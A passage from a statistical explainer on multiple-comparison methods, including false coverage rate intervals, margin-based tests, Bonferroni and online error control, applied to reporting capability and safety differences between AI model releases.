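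Choosing the margin after seeing the result causes the same problem. If the analyst always picks the largest margin that the estimate clears, the interval extends 1.645 standard errors below the estimate and 1.96 above it, and it misses a large true difference 7.5% of the time. The early-exit interval therefore requires a margin fixed in advance, whereas the symmetric interval is the same for every margin.

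### When the interval ends exactly on the margin

Excluding a value is not very informative if the interval ends right next to it. With a band of zero width and ψ = 0.7, an estimate of 2 standard errors gives an interval from 0 to 3.96, excluding 0. This shows that the new model is better, but the improvement could be arbitrarily small. The symmetric interval is hardly more useful, since it starts at 0.04. But at ψ = 0.95 and an estimate of 2.7, the symmetric interval starts at 0.74, while the other still starts at 0.

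Frostig and colleagues take up the statistician John Tukey's 1991 ranking of what analysts should establish about an effect: first its direction, then its minimum size, then its maximum size. An interval that has an endpoint at zero shows only the direction.

Frostig and colleagues' direction-preferring interval reduces the problem by treating the two directions differently. The analyst names a preferred direction before seeing the data. If it is positive, the regions for positive differences stay symmetric, and only the regions for zero and for negative differences down to −1.96 become lopsided. The analyst also sets how much longer the lopsided regions may be than the symmetric ones. Frostig and colleagues recommend a factor of 1.3, because longer regions bring almost no further gain.

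With that setting, the interval excludes negative values once the estimate reaches 1.65. Its lower end is zero only for estimates between 1.65 and 1.96, and above 1.96 the interval is identical to the symmetric one. The lower end of the modified Pratt interval with the same factor stays at zero until the estimate reaches 3.45. Frostig and colleagues also prove that, for any positive true difference, the set of values that fit the estimate is on average no longer than the symmetric interval.

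The direction-preferring interval can be less informative about declines than the symmetric one. For estimates between −1.96 and −3.45, its upper end is exactly zero. At an estimate of −3, it shows only that there is no improvement, while the symmetric interval shows a decline of at least 1.04 standard errors. It is still better than an interval that simply gives the two ends unequal error rates. Such an interval, from y − 1.65 to y + 3.45, is 30% longer than the symmetric one at every estimate and cannot show a decline until the estimate falls below −3.45.

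For a safety metric, an evaluator would probably choose an interval that favours detecting harm. An estimated rise in unauthorised actions of 1.8 standard errors would then be enough to establish a rise, which it would not be with the symmetric interval. The evaluator would know less about the size of an improvement, but that matters less when deciding whether to delay a release. The choice has to be recorded beforehand, because an analyst who makes it after seeing which way the estimate points will wrongly report a rise or fall about 10% of the time when the models are equal.

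Frostig and colleagues applied their interval to a trial of fish oil with 22 secondary outcomes. On five of these, the ordinary 95% interval excluded "no effect". After adjusting for the selection of five outcomes out of 22, the symmetric intervals still showed a benefit for one outcome, and the direction-preferring intervals showed a benefit for four. But three of those four intervals end exactly at "no effect". For one heart procedure, for example, the interval for the rate with fish oil relative to placebo runs from 0.68 to 1. Direction-preferring intervals therefore produce fewer uninformative endpoints in the preferred direction, but all three of the additional findings here have one.

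The objection is much weaker for a band with a positive margin. An interval that starts at 2 points already shows a difference large enough to matter, provided the margin was well chosen. The lower end of MQC_δ also rises above the margin as soon as the estimate passes the exit point. A preferred direction would add little here. With δ = 0.25, it could lower the exit point from 2.02 to about 1.89 standard errors, but with δ = 1 it would lower it by only about 0.001, because the interval already puts nearly all of its 5% on one side.

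## How are material differences picked from many metrics?

An early-exit interval applies to one metric. With 40 metrics, the analyst also has to decide which differences to declare material, and the reported intervals have to stay reliable even though the analyst chose them because they lie far from zero.

Ordinary 95% intervals fail this requirement. Suppose two models are equally good on 40 independent metrics, and a report gives an interval only for the metric with the largest observed difference. That interval misses the true difference whenever any of the 40 intervals would, so it contains the true difference only 13% of the time instead of 95%.

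### The false coverage rate

In *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues (2005) proposed measuring this problem with the false coverage rate (FCR). The FCR is the expected proportion of the intervals printed in the report that miss the true difference, with the proportion set to zero if the report prints none. It is the counterpart of the false discovery rate (FDR), with intervals that miss the true value in place of false discoveries.

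Morrison and Simon (2017) point out in *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* that no method can make the stronger guarantee that any printed interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference. If every true difference is zero and the analyst prints only intervals that exclude zero, all the printed intervals are wrong. The same happens with a null band if every true difference lies inside the band and the analyst prints only intervals entirely outside it. The FCR can still be low, because most reports would print no intervals and count as free of errors.

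If an analyst has a single metric and reports its 95% interval only when the interval falls outside the band, the FCR is still at most 5%. The interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, whether or not the analyst reports it, so it cannot be both reported and wrong more often than that. This reasoning fails with several metrics, because the FCR measures misses as a share of the reported intervals, not of all the metrics.

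For example, suppose a report covers 40 independent metrics, each with a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2 points. The true difference is 5 points for four of them and exactly 2 points, the edge of the band, for the other 36. The 95% early-exit interval leaves the band for nearly all of the four and, by chance, for about two of the 36. The report therefore includes about six intervals, about two of which are wrong, so the FCR is about 30%. This is close to a worst case. If the 36 true differences were 1.5 points, the FCR would be about 11%, still more than twice the nominal 5%.

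### Widening the printed intervals

An analyst could report every interval at level 1 − q/m, where m is the number of metrics and q is the permitted FCR. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance that any interval misses its true value below q, which is stricter than controlling the FCR requires.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's adjustment uses level 1 − Rq/m instead. If the analyst reports R = 5 of m = 20 intervals and q is 10%, each interval has level 1 − 5 × 0.10/20 = 97.5%. If the analyst reports all 20, the level is 90%, with no adjustment, because the analyst hasn't selected anything. If the analyst reports only one, the level is 99.5%, the same as Bonferroni's.

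Benjamini recalls that working on the FCR led him and Yekutieli to distinguish two goals that statisticians had treated as one. Simultaneous inference makes all the intervals right at once with high probability, so a reader can safely pick any of them. Selective inference corrects only for the analyst's choice of which results to show, which he argues is enough in most large problems.

A chosen metric may no longer qualify if its interval is widened after the choice. Suppose six of 20 unadjusted 90% intervals lie entirely outside the band. At the adjusted level of 97%, one of the six may overlap the band, and the report would then list a difference as material beside an interval that includes immaterial differences.

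### The procedure, step by step

Weinstein and Yekutieli avoid the contradiction by letting the widened intervals decide which metrics to declare. For m metrics with the same standard error and the same margin δ, the steps are:

1. Order the metrics by the size of the estimated difference, ignoring its sign, from largest to smallest.
2. For each rank r, build the interval for the r-th metric at level 1 − rq/m.
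3. Find the largest r for which this interval lies wholly above δ or wholly below −δ. Call it R.
4. Declare the R metrics with the largest estimates, and print an interval for each at level 1 − Rq/m.

If no interval in step 3 leaves the band, no material differences are declared. Any interval that meets the conditions below will work, but the early-exit interval yields more declared differences than the symmetric one.

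This example applies the procedure to 20 metrics, with q = 10%, a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2 points. The table shows the seven largest estimates.

| Rank r | Estimate (points) | Level | Interval leaves the band at | Outside the band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 99.5% | 4.06 | Yes |
| 2 | −5.2 | 99.0% | 3.86 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 | 98.5% | 3.74 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.6 | 98.0% | 3.64 | No |
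| 5 | 3.6 | 97.5% | 3.57 | Yes |
| 6 | 3.3 | 97.0% | 3.50 | No |
| 7 | 2.9 | 96.5% | 3.45 | No |

None of the remaining 13 metrics can qualify, because even at rank 20 an estimate would have to reach 3.03 points. The largest rank with a "yes" is 5, so the analyst declares five material differences, including the one at rank 4. As in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), it would be a mistake to stop at the first failure. The five printed intervals all have level 97.5%:

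| Estimate | Printed interval |
|---|---|
| 8.0 | 6.21 to 9.79 |
| −5.2 | −6.99 to −3.63 |
| 4.6 | 3.03 to 6.39 |
| 3.6 | 2.03 to 5.39 |
| 3.6 | 2.03 to 5.39 |

Bonferroni's 99.5% intervals would lie outside the band for only three metrics, and unadjusted 90% intervals for six. The same procedure with symmetric intervals would also give three declarations, so the early exit accounts for two of the five here.

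The number of metrics declared material also depends on which other metrics are in the report. If the developer adds 20 metrics on which the models barely differ, m rises to 40, every level becomes stricter and the two estimates of 3.6 points no longer qualify. If the developer instead adds 20 easy metrics on which the new model is far ahead, m and R both rise, the level falls to 93.5% and the estimate of 3.3 points counts as material. A developer could therefore raise or lower the number of material differences by adding metrics, so the list of metrics has to be fixed in advance, like the margins. Running the procedure separately on the safety metrics would also stop large capability gains from loosening the level used for safety findings.

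### Why the error rate holds

The proof relies on one fact: changing a declared metric's estimate doesn't change how many metrics the analyst declares, as long as that metric is still declared. In the example, the third estimate is 4.6 points and the analyst declares five metrics. The analyst would still declare five if that estimate were 100 points or only 3.58. If it were 3.5, the analyst would declare only two, and this metric would not be one of them.

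For each metric i, let Kᵢ be the number of declarations if that metric's estimate were extremely large and all the others stayed the same. If metric i is declared, the actual number of declarations, R, equals Kᵢ. If the metrics' errors are independent of one another, Kᵢ is independent of the error in metric i's estimate, because Kᵢ depends only on the other metrics.

Suppose Kᵢ = k. If the analyst declares metric i, its interval has level 1 − kq/m, which misses the true difference with probability at most kq/m. The probability that the interval is both printed and wrong cannot be higher. Each wrong interval adds 1/k to V/R, because the report prints k intervals. So metric i adds at most

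(1/k) × (kq/m) = q/m

to the FCR, whatever the value of k. Adding this up over all m metrics gives at most q.

The bound of kq/m limits the probability that an interval is printed and misses the true difference. Among printed intervals, the probability of a miss can be higher than kq/m. If a metric's true difference lies inside the band, its interval is rarely printed, but any interval that is printed misses the true difference.

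Weinstein and Yekutieli place two conditions on the intervals. Raising the confidence level may only extend an interval, so that a 99% interval contains the 95% interval for the same estimate. The interval must also treat the two directions as mirror images, with a lower end that rises as a positive estimate grows. Together these ensure that a stricter level never lets an interval leave the band sooner, and that an interval which has left the band stays out as the estimate grows. (For a narrow range of large estimates, the early-exit interval slightly violates the first condition, but the proof uses the condition only to put the exit points in order, and they remain in order.)

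Independence is the most doubtful assumption for benchmarks. The proof requires that the errors in the estimates be uncorrelated. A model that is better at one coding test is often better at another, but this similarity in the true differences does not by itself violate the assumption.

### When standard errors differ

The theorem also assumes that every estimate has the same known error distribution, symmetric around zero. Real reports don't meet this assumption, because a score on a benchmark with 14,000 questions has a much smaller standard error than a score on one with 500 tasks.

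If the analyst only wants to know which model is better on each metric, dividing each estimate by its standard error makes the estimates comparable across metrics. When a difference must exceed a margin to matter, this division also rescales the margin. A margin of 2 points is 2.5 standard errors on one metric and perhaps 10 on another, so the largest standardized estimate may not be the strongest evidence of a material difference.

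The analyst can instead order the metrics by their p-values against the band, smallest first, calculating each with that metric's own margin and standard error. An early-exit interval at level 1 − α leaves the band exactly when this p-value is at most α. Step 3 then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rq/m, which is BH applied to tests of the interval null hypothesis. The analyst reports each declared metric's interval at level 1 − Rq/m, using that metric's own band. Weinstein and Yekutieli's theorem doesn't cover this version, but the proof still works because a declared metric's own p-value still cannot affect the number of declarations.

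Suppose a coding score rises by 3.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a margin of 2, while the rate of harmful answers rises by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.3 and a margin of 0.2. The p-values for testing whether each change exceeds its margin are 0.023 for coding and 0.010 for harmful answers. Harmful answers therefore rank first, although their estimated change is a quarter as large. Ranking by p-value also lets the analyst use a different margin for each direction, or an exact test for a metric with few failures, as long as the interval matches the test.

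### Wrong intervals and wrong claims

Each printed interval supports a claim that the true difference is above δ or below −δ. If the claim is wrong, the interval misses the true difference, so there can't be more wrong claims than intervals that miss. An FCR of at most 10% therefore guarantees that the FDR, the expected share of wrong claims, is also at most 10%. Wrong claims include those that name the wrong model as better.

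An interval can miss the true difference even when the claim of a material improvement is correct. This happens if the true difference is 6 points and the printed interval runs from 2.03 to 5.39. An analyst who cared only about the claims could instead print "more than 2 points" for each declared metric. The rate of wrong intervals would then equal the rate of false claims, but readers would learn nothing more about the size of the differences.

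A common alternative is to choose the metrics first and then build intervals that account for the selection, so that each interval covers the true value in 90% of the cases where it is reported. These intervals can contradict the claims they accompany. On the brain-imaging data described earlier, Weinstein and Yekutieli used BH to select 43,804 correlations and then built intervals of this kind. Of those intervals, 28,082 (64%) contained both positive and negative values, even though the selection step had already declared each correlation positive or negative.

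They also prove that no design could remove the conflict. Suppose such an interval always took a side, and the true difference were zero. A wholly positive interval would then be wrong, so it could appear at most 10% of the time. If the true difference were slightly above zero, an interval with no positive values would be wrong, so it too could appear at most 10% of the time. The probabilities barely change between zero and a value just above it, so at zero the two kinds together could appear at most 20% of the time, not the 100% that always taking a side requires.

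### A simulation with 200 true differences

Weinstein and Yekutieli tested their procedure on simulated data with a band of zero width, so the task was to find the sign of each difference. They drew 160 mostly small true differences, averaging half a standard error in size, and 40 larger ones centred on three standard errors. They gave each a random sign, added random error and set q to 20%.

| Method | Signs declared |
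|---|---|
| BH at 20% | 55 |
| Weinstein and Yekutieli's procedure at 20% | 74 |
| BH at 40% | 77 |

The procedure declared about a third more signs than BH at the same level, and nearly as many as BH at twice the level. Of its 74 intervals, 14 (19%) missed the true difference, just under the permitted 20%. Most of the intervals were also shorter than the symmetric ones that would accompany BH's 55 selections, partly because intervals need less widening when more of them are reported.

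The 19% comes from a single simulated dataset, so it is only an illustration. A theorem gives stronger evidence that the procedure's error rate can be a large share of the rate it permits. Weinstein and Yekutieli prove that the FCR with their modified interval is at least q/2 when the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the band has zero width, q is below 25%, and ψ, which sets how early the interval determines the sign, is below 0.9. This minimum does not hold with a margin. If every true difference is zero and the band is several standard errors wide, the analyst almost never declares anything and the FCR is close to zero.

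### From 36,131 signs to nine large correlations

In the brain-imaging study, establishing a correlation's size was much harder than establishing its sign. With q at 10%, the procedure determined the sign of 36,131 of the 382,362 correlations but identified only nine, all positive, as beyond 0.2.

The margin explains only part of this drop. The 36,131 sign intervals each had a confidence level of about 99.1%. Under the usual approximation for 16 people, an observed correlation had to reach about 0.58 to establish its sign. It would have had to reach about 0.69 to show, at the same confidence level, that the true correlation was above 0.2.

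Far fewer correlations reach that threshold, however, so R falls and the procedure requires a higher confidence level. This raises the threshold again and removes more correlations. With nine declarations, each interval has a confidence level of 1 − 9 × 0.10/382,362, or about 99.9998%, and an observed correlation has to reach about 0.90.

Weinstein and Yekutieli warn that reporting only those of the 36,131 sign intervals that lie above 0.2 brings back the original selection problem. Intervals at the 99.1% level are wide enough when a report includes all of them, but not when it includes only the most striking.

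More than nine of the correlations may exceed 0.2. Sixteen people are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and a true correlation of 0.5 would almost never produce an observed value of 0.90. Most of the other correlations are therefore undetermined. An evaluation report should likewise describe metrics that miss the threshold as undetermined, unless an equivalence test shows that their differences are negligible.

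Testing many metrics would raise the threshold much less in a typical evaluation report, which has dozens of metrics instead of hundreds of thousands. With 40 metrics, q at 5%, a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2, if only one difference is declared material, its estimate has to reach 4.42 points. If it were the only metric in the report, it would have to reach 3.32. Quadrupling the number of test items would halve the standard error and lower the 40-metric threshold from 4.42 to 3.21, which is below the single-metric threshold of 3.32.

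### The top of the list is less reliable

The FCR is an average over all the printed intervals, and those readers notice most can be wrong more often than the rest. Morrison and Simon simulated 1,000 estimates whose true values were all zero. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time overall, but almost never for the 65 most extreme estimates. Morrison and Simon found the same pattern, in milder form, in two methods designed to control the FCR. Both methods reached the correct average by covering too few of the top-ranked true values and too many of those further down.

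They propose controlling the coverage at each rank separately, so that over many reports the interval for the largest estimate contains the true value 90% of the time, as does the interval for the second largest, and so on. This also controls the FCR when the analyst selects from the top of the same ranking. Their method estimates the bias at each rank by simulating new data from the observed estimates. Coverage came close to 90% in most tests, but fell short for a few estimates when most true values were zero and a handful were larger. An evaluation report could easily have that mix of true values, and 40 metrics provide much less data for estimating the bias than 1,000 do. The method also doesn't ensure that the interval for a declared metric lies outside the null band.

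An FCR-adjusted interval is valid only for the list of selected metrics it was calculated for. Suppose the developer in the 20-metric example announces only the two largest of the five declared differences, the gain of 8.0 points and the loss of 5.2. The announcement selects two metrics out of 20 instead of five, so its intervals need a level of 99% instead of 97.5%. The interval for the loss then runs from −7.26 to −3.34 instead of −6.99 to −3.63. The loss is still material, but copying the narrower interval from the full report would overstate how precisely the developer measured it.

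## Does the ordinary procedure already protect against trivial findings?

Many analysts already apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) to tests against zero, which is simpler than testing against a margin. BH limits the expected share of declared differences that don't exist. It may also limit the share that exist but are too small to matter, depending on how large the margin is relative to the standard error.

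### The FDR curve

Gao, Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Simultaneous false discovery rate control in location families*, calculate the false discovery rate (FDR) at every possible threshold instead of only at zero. They test in one direction, and the effects they look for are the low ones, such as a treatment that reduces a risk. The rate of harmful answers works the same way. If θᵢ is the true change in metric i, a negative value is a fall in harmful answers and therefore an improvement. For a threshold t, the FDR curve is

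FDR(t) = expected value of (declared metrics with θᵢ ≥ t) / (declared metrics),

counted as zero when nothing is declared. At t = 0 it gives the expected share of declared falls that are not falls at all. At t = −2 points it also counts falls of 2 points or less.

Gao and colleagues prove that running BH only against zero limits the whole curve. The table shows the limits for 40 independent metrics and q = 5%, with thresholds in standard errors.

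| Threshold t | Declared falls that count as wrong | Limit on their expected share |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Rate rose by 1 or more | 0.4% |
| +0.5 | Rate rose by 0.5 or more | 1.6% |
| 0 | Rate did not fall | 5% |
| −0.25 | Rate fell by 0.25 or less, or not at all | 11% |
| −0.5 | Rate fell by 0.5 or less, or not at all | 23% |
| −1 | Rate fell by 1 or less, or not at all | 86% |
| −1.1 and below | Rate fell by 1.1 or less, or not at all | No limit |

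BH's cutoff for a p-value lies between q/m, when it flags one metric as improved, and q, when it flags all m. Even at the most lenient cutoff, an estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below zero to pass. A metric that truly rose by one standard error produces such an estimate only 0.4% of the time, so BH rarely flags a metric as improved when it clearly worsened.

For small true falls, the strictest cutoff gives the limit. There, an estimate has to be 3.02 standard errors below zero. A metric with no true change passes 0.125% of the time, and one with a true fall of half a standard error passes 0.58% of the time, or 4.65 times as often. Multiplying q by 4.65 gives 23%. In general, the limit for a negative threshold is

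m × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q/m) + |t|), or 1 if that is smaller.

If all 40 rates fell by exactly half a standard error, BH would declare one or more of these drops at least 21% of the time, and every declaration would count as wrong at that threshold, so the limit is not just a loose bound.

With a standard error of 0.8 points, a margin of 2 points is 2.5 standard errors, far beyond the point where BH stops limiting the share of trivial findings. Adding test items shrinks the standard error, so the same margin spans even more standard errors. BH against zero at 5% guarantees a share of trivial findings below 10% only if the margin is at most about 0.2 standard errors. For a 2-point margin, the standard error would have to be about 9 points, as it would be on a benchmark of roughly 23 tasks if the models disagree on a fifth of them. An evaluation report that uses benchmarks of ordinary size therefore needs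 an explicit margin.

If an analyst uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 5% to test whether falls exceed a margin of 2.5 standard errors, the expected share of declared falls where there was no true fall of any size is below 0.002%. The analyst therefore does not need a separate test against zero.

### Several limits at once

Gao and colleagues also generalise BH so that the analyst can set limits at several thresholds. Suppose at most 5% of the declared falls may be no falls at all, and at most 20% may be falls of 2 points or less. The steps are:

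1. For each metric, calculate a one-sided p-value against each threshold.
2. Divide each p-value by the share permitted at that threshold, and keep the largest result.
3. Apply BH to these results with q = 1, which means finding the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r/m.

For an estimated fall of 3.6 points with a standard error of 0.8, the p-value against zero is about 0.000003, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.00007. The p-value against a fall of 2 points is 0.023, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.114. The larger result is 0.114, so in a report with 40 metrics, this fall can be declared only if at least five metrics are declared in total.

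The guarantee covers all thresholds together. Even if a reader chooses a threshold after seeing the results, the share of wrong declarations, divided by the limit at that threshold, still averages at most one. This partly resolves disagreement over the published margin. The guarantee applies to the full list of declarations, not to a few that the reader picks from it. It also covers only one direction, so an analyst who wants to declare both falls and rises can run the procedure once for each, with half the permitted share each time.

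Gao and colleagues tried this on 3,170 genes from hereditary breast tumours, comparing tumours with BRCA1 mutations to those with BRCA2 mutations. They set limits of 10% at no change, 20% at a 5% change in the direction of interest and 5% at a 5% change in the opposite direction. They declared 319 genes with all three limits, and 350, 331 and 380 with one limit at a time. The combination is stricter because each gene has to meet the limit that is hardest for it, which depends on how precisely the gene was measured.

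They recommend the smallest set of limits that keeps the whole curve below its targets, and say that any one of the three was enough here. Their formula seems to contradict this. For a gene with the median standard error, the 10% limit at zero only guarantees that the curve is no higher than 29% at the 5% change, which misses the 20% target. An analyst should therefore check the formula before dropping a limit. The check requires the standard errors but not the results.

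The counts are fairly close because a 5% change was only about a quarter of the typical standard error. The margin in an evaluation report is usually several standard errors, so adding it would remove many more declarations.

### Why tests against a band waste some of their error allowance

Under BH's assumptions, a metric with no material difference has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For an interval null hypothesis, this is true only when the true difference is at the edge of the band. If two models are equal and the margin is 2.5 standard errors, the chance is about 3 in 100,000, and most p-values are close to 1. Statisticians call such p-values conservative or inflated. When most true differences are well inside the band, the real error rate is far below q, and the analyst misses material differences for no benefit.

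*Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) gives an extreme example of 100 p-values, two equal to 0.001 and 98 equal to 1. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.001 by 100, giving 0.1, so neither small p-value is significant. The 98 p-values of 1 show that most of the tests were conservative, but the analyst can't delete them, because choosing which tests to count after seeing the data invalidates the error rate.

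*Gaining power in multiple testing of interval hypotheses via conditionalization* (Ellis, Pecanka and Goeman, 2018) proposes removing metrics with large p-values by a fixed rule and adjusting the p-values that remain. The analyst chooses a cutoff λ in advance, typically 0.5. Metrics with p-values above λ are not declared and no longer count towards m. The analyst divides the remaining p-values by λ and applies BH to those alone. The division corrects for the removal. When the true difference is exactly at the edge of the band, a p-value known to be below 0.5 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so doubling it restores the usual scale of 0 to 1.

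Suppose a report has 40 metrics, each with a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2 points, q is 5%, and only one difference is material. Under ordinary BH, the estimate of that difference has to reach 4.42 points to be declared material. Discarding p-values above 0.5 and doubling the rest before applying BH can lower this threshold. If the models are equal on the other 39 metrics, all 39 are discarded about 61% of the time, and the estimate then has to reach only 3.57 points. If the report had a single metric, the threshold under ordinary BH would be 3.32 points.

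The gain is smaller when several metrics remain after the cutoff. In the earlier example with 20 metrics and q at 10%, suppose the seven largest estimates remain. The estimate needed for a sixth declaration falls from 3.50 to 3.37 points, so the sixth-largest estimate, 3.3, is still too small. As a rule of thumb, Ellis and colleagues expect a gain when more true differences are deep inside the band than outside it. If most true differences are near the edge, the loss from dividing by λ can exceed the gain from the shorter list.

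Their simulations used a cutoff of 0.5, held the number of real effects fixed, and added more and more true null hypotheses, each two standard errors inside the null region. Ordinary Bonferroni lost power quickly, while the conditional version lost it much more slowly. They also tested 3,003 pairs of questions from a real 78-question exam for negative covariance. The smallest Bonferroni-corrected p-value was 0.73 with the ordinary method and 0.14 with the conditional one. In another example, they report that the p-value drops from 0.21 to 0.04, but this leaves out the division by the cutoff, λ. With a cutoff of 0.5, the correct p-value is 0.08, which is not significant at 5%.

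The first of the method's two main conditions is that the p-values are independent. If two p-values always add up to 1, the conditional Bonferroni method with a cutoff of 0.9 has an error rate of 9% instead of 5%. Ellis and colleagues conjecture that positive correlation is harmless for that method, and their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

The second condition is that, among p-values below any cutoff, small ones are no more common than they would be if the true difference were at the edge of the band. This holds for normally distributed estimates but often fails for counts, so the method is unsuitable for safety tests with only a few failures.

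Their theorem covers only the declarations, so it doesn't guarantee the coverage of the intervals. If k metrics survive the cutoff and R of them are declared, a natural choice is to print each interval at level 1 − λRq/k, the level at which the last declared interval must lie outside the band. A metric with a material difference survives the cutoff with probability at least λ, so looking only at survivors can multiply its miss rate by at most 1/λ. The factor of λ in the interval level offsets this increase.

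Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values*, recover more power by estimating the distribution of the null p-values. In their simulations, the conditional method kept the FDR below its limit but was still stricter than necessary, while their method stayed close to the limit and found more effects. However, they had 5,000 tests to estimate the distribution from, and forty metrics are probably too few.

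### Bonferroni and its simple intervals

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, defends the Bonferroni correction for experiments at the music-streaming company Spotify, mainly because its intervals have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true values. For 40 metrics and a standard error of 0.8 points, each interval extends 2.6 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary 95% interval.

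Readers can use these wider intervals however they like, such as by quoting only the largest gain or applying their own margin to every metric, and the 95% guarantee still holds. Intervals adjusted for the false coverage rate (FCR) don't allow this. Schultzberg argues that simplicity matters because colleagues simplify experimental results as they pass them on. People do much the same with model evaluations.

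He estimates that Bonferroni loses fairly little power compared with BH. In a simulation with eight independent metrics, each with a small real effect, BH found at least one effect 83.0% of the time and Bonferroni 78.3%. With only one real effect, the difference was less than a percentage point. Across 1,296 Spotify experiments, 23.1% of changes qualified for launch under Bonferroni, 28.0% under BH and 32.3% with no correction.

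An evaluation report should list all the material differences, so finding at least one effect is a lenient measure. In a report with 40 metrics, q at 5% and a margin of 2 points, a true difference of 4.5 points has a 54% chance of being declared under Bonferroni, and about an 81% chance under BH if there are ten declarations in total. Spotify's experiments also have a median of only two success metrics, so the correction there is mild.

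Schultzberg reduces the correction further by applying it only to success metrics, of which at least one must improve, and not to guardrail metrics, which must all be shown not to have become materially worse. A release rule that requires a model to pass ten safety tests needs no correction either. A model that is materially worse on one of the tests can be released only if it passes that test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. However, if the ten tests are independent and each has 80% power, a model that is no worse on any of them passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that rate requires many more items in each test.

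### When should a safety report allow no wrong claims?

Like Benjamini and Hochberg, Schultzberg bases the choice between the familywise error rate and the FDR on how much damage a single false claim does. The two rates can differ noticeably even when few effects are real. In his simulations with one real, easily detected effect, BH with the FDR level set at 5% made at least one false claim about 9% of the time.

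For safety metrics, the harm from a wrong claim depends on what people do in response. If a developer drops a safeguard because of a wrong claim that the model is materially safer, that one claim can cause harm that the other, correct claims don't offset. Claims like this need Bonferroni. A wrongly declared regression usually leads only to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed one can reach users. FDR control is therefore better for a list of possible regressions, since it finds more of the real ones. One report can use both methods if the evaluators assign each claim to a group in advance.

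### Metrics that arrive release after release

A developer that publishes a report with every release tests the same metrics repeatedly. Controlling the FDR within each report doesn't control it across the series. Suppose 20 releases in a row have no material differences, and BH has an independent 5% chance of making a false declaration in each. The chance of at least one false declaration is 64%, and since any declaration would be false, the FDR for the whole series is also 64%. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in simulations that ran BH at 5% on successive batches.

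Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, developed a version of interval reporting for results that arrive one at a time. Before seeing metric i, the analyst sets its error level αᵢ, using only the record of which earlier metrics were reported. The analyst then builds an interval at level 1 − αᵢ and reports it only if it lies wholly outside the null band. The levels must always satisfy

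α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T ≤ α × (number of intervals reported so far, or 1 if there are none).

Every reported interval adds to the error budget, and every metric tested uses some of it. If the results are independent, the false coverage rate (FCR) stays below α at every point in the series, even if nobody knows how many releases there will be. In one example, researchers report only drugs that are more than 10% better or more than 5% worse than the standard treatment.

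The main drawback is that the significance levels become very strict during a long run without findings. With the default settings, α at 10%, a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2, the estimate for the first metric must reach 4.25 points to be reported. If nothing has been reported by then, the threshold rises to 5.12 points for the 40th metric and 5.42 for the 200th. A developer should therefore test the most important metrics first.

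The procedure is also more conservative than its limit requires. In one simulation, the task was to find the sign of each of 10,000 true values, 90% of which were practically zero. The FCR was about 3%, although the limit was 10%, and the intervals for large effects were excessively long. Using the early-exit interval instead of the symmetric one raised the average number of reported intervals from 133 to 154.

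All the metrics for one release usually arrive together, so running BH on each release as a batch is a better fit. Zrnic and colleagues adjust the level for each batch according to earlier declarations. In one version, a developer planning five releases with 40 metrics each could divide an overall 10% level equally and test the first release at 2%. If it declares five differences, the level for the second release rises to 2.25%. At 2%, a lone material difference has to reach 4.63 points to be declared, compared with 4.25 if the developer tested that release by itself at 10%. This method controls wrong declarations but doesn't provide intervals.

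A developer that wants at most a 5% chance of making any wrong claim in the whole series can use a fixed sequence of significance levels that add up to 5%. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) improves on this by skipping p-values above a cutoff and rescaling the rest, as Ellis and colleagues do. Metrics well inside the band then use up less of the 5%.

Most readers of a new report only want to know how the latest model differs from the previous one, so control within the report is enough for them. Control across releases matters when a developer makes claims about the whole series, for example by listing every material safety improvement over two years.

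Such a series rarely meets the independence condition. If a developer compares each release with the one before, every model's score is used in two comparisons, first as the new model and then as the old one. A lucky score makes the first difference too high and the next one too low. Rerunning the older model for each comparison removes the part of this error due to random variation between runs, but the part due to the choice of test items remains unless the developer also uses new items.

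## What happens when benchmark scores are correlated?

When one model appears in two comparisons, a lucky score for that model distorts both. Errors can also be correlated within a single report, because its metrics often share test items, a grader or a baseline model. The proof that the false coverage rate (FCR) stays below q assumes independent errors. The bound still holds under some kinds of correlation, but not all.

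### Similar abilities do not break the assumption

Leaderboard scores are strongly correlated across models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. This doesn't violate the proof's independence assumption, which applies only to the errors in the estimates. The proof treats the true differences as fixed numbers, which could even all be equal.

Suppose a new model truly leads an old one by 3 points on each of two coding benchmarks with separate tasks. If evaluators drew new tasks for both benchmarks, getting tasks that happened to favor the new model on one would not make that more likely on the other. The errors in the two estimated leads are therefore independent, even though the true leads are identical. The correlation that matters is between the estimates across repeated tests of the same two models, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

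Errors are correlated when metrics share a source of randomness, such as test items. If a report gives a model's lead on a whole benchmark and also on a random half of its items, the two errors have a correlation of about 0.71 (√f for a random fraction f of the items). A single agent run may supply several metrics, such as the success rate and the number of unauthorised actions, so one unlucky run affects them all. A language-model judge that happens to favour the new model's style raises every score it gives that model. Each benchmark's standard error already accounts for clustering among its own items.

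### Two models and one baseline

Suppose a report compares two new models, A and C, with the same older model, B. Each model attempts its own random draw of items, and each score has an error variance of v. Both differences, A − B and C − B, have a variance of 2v. Their covariance is v, because B's error enters both, so

correlation = v / 2v = 0.5.

If all three models attempt the same items, the correlation is still 0.5, provided their scores have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations.

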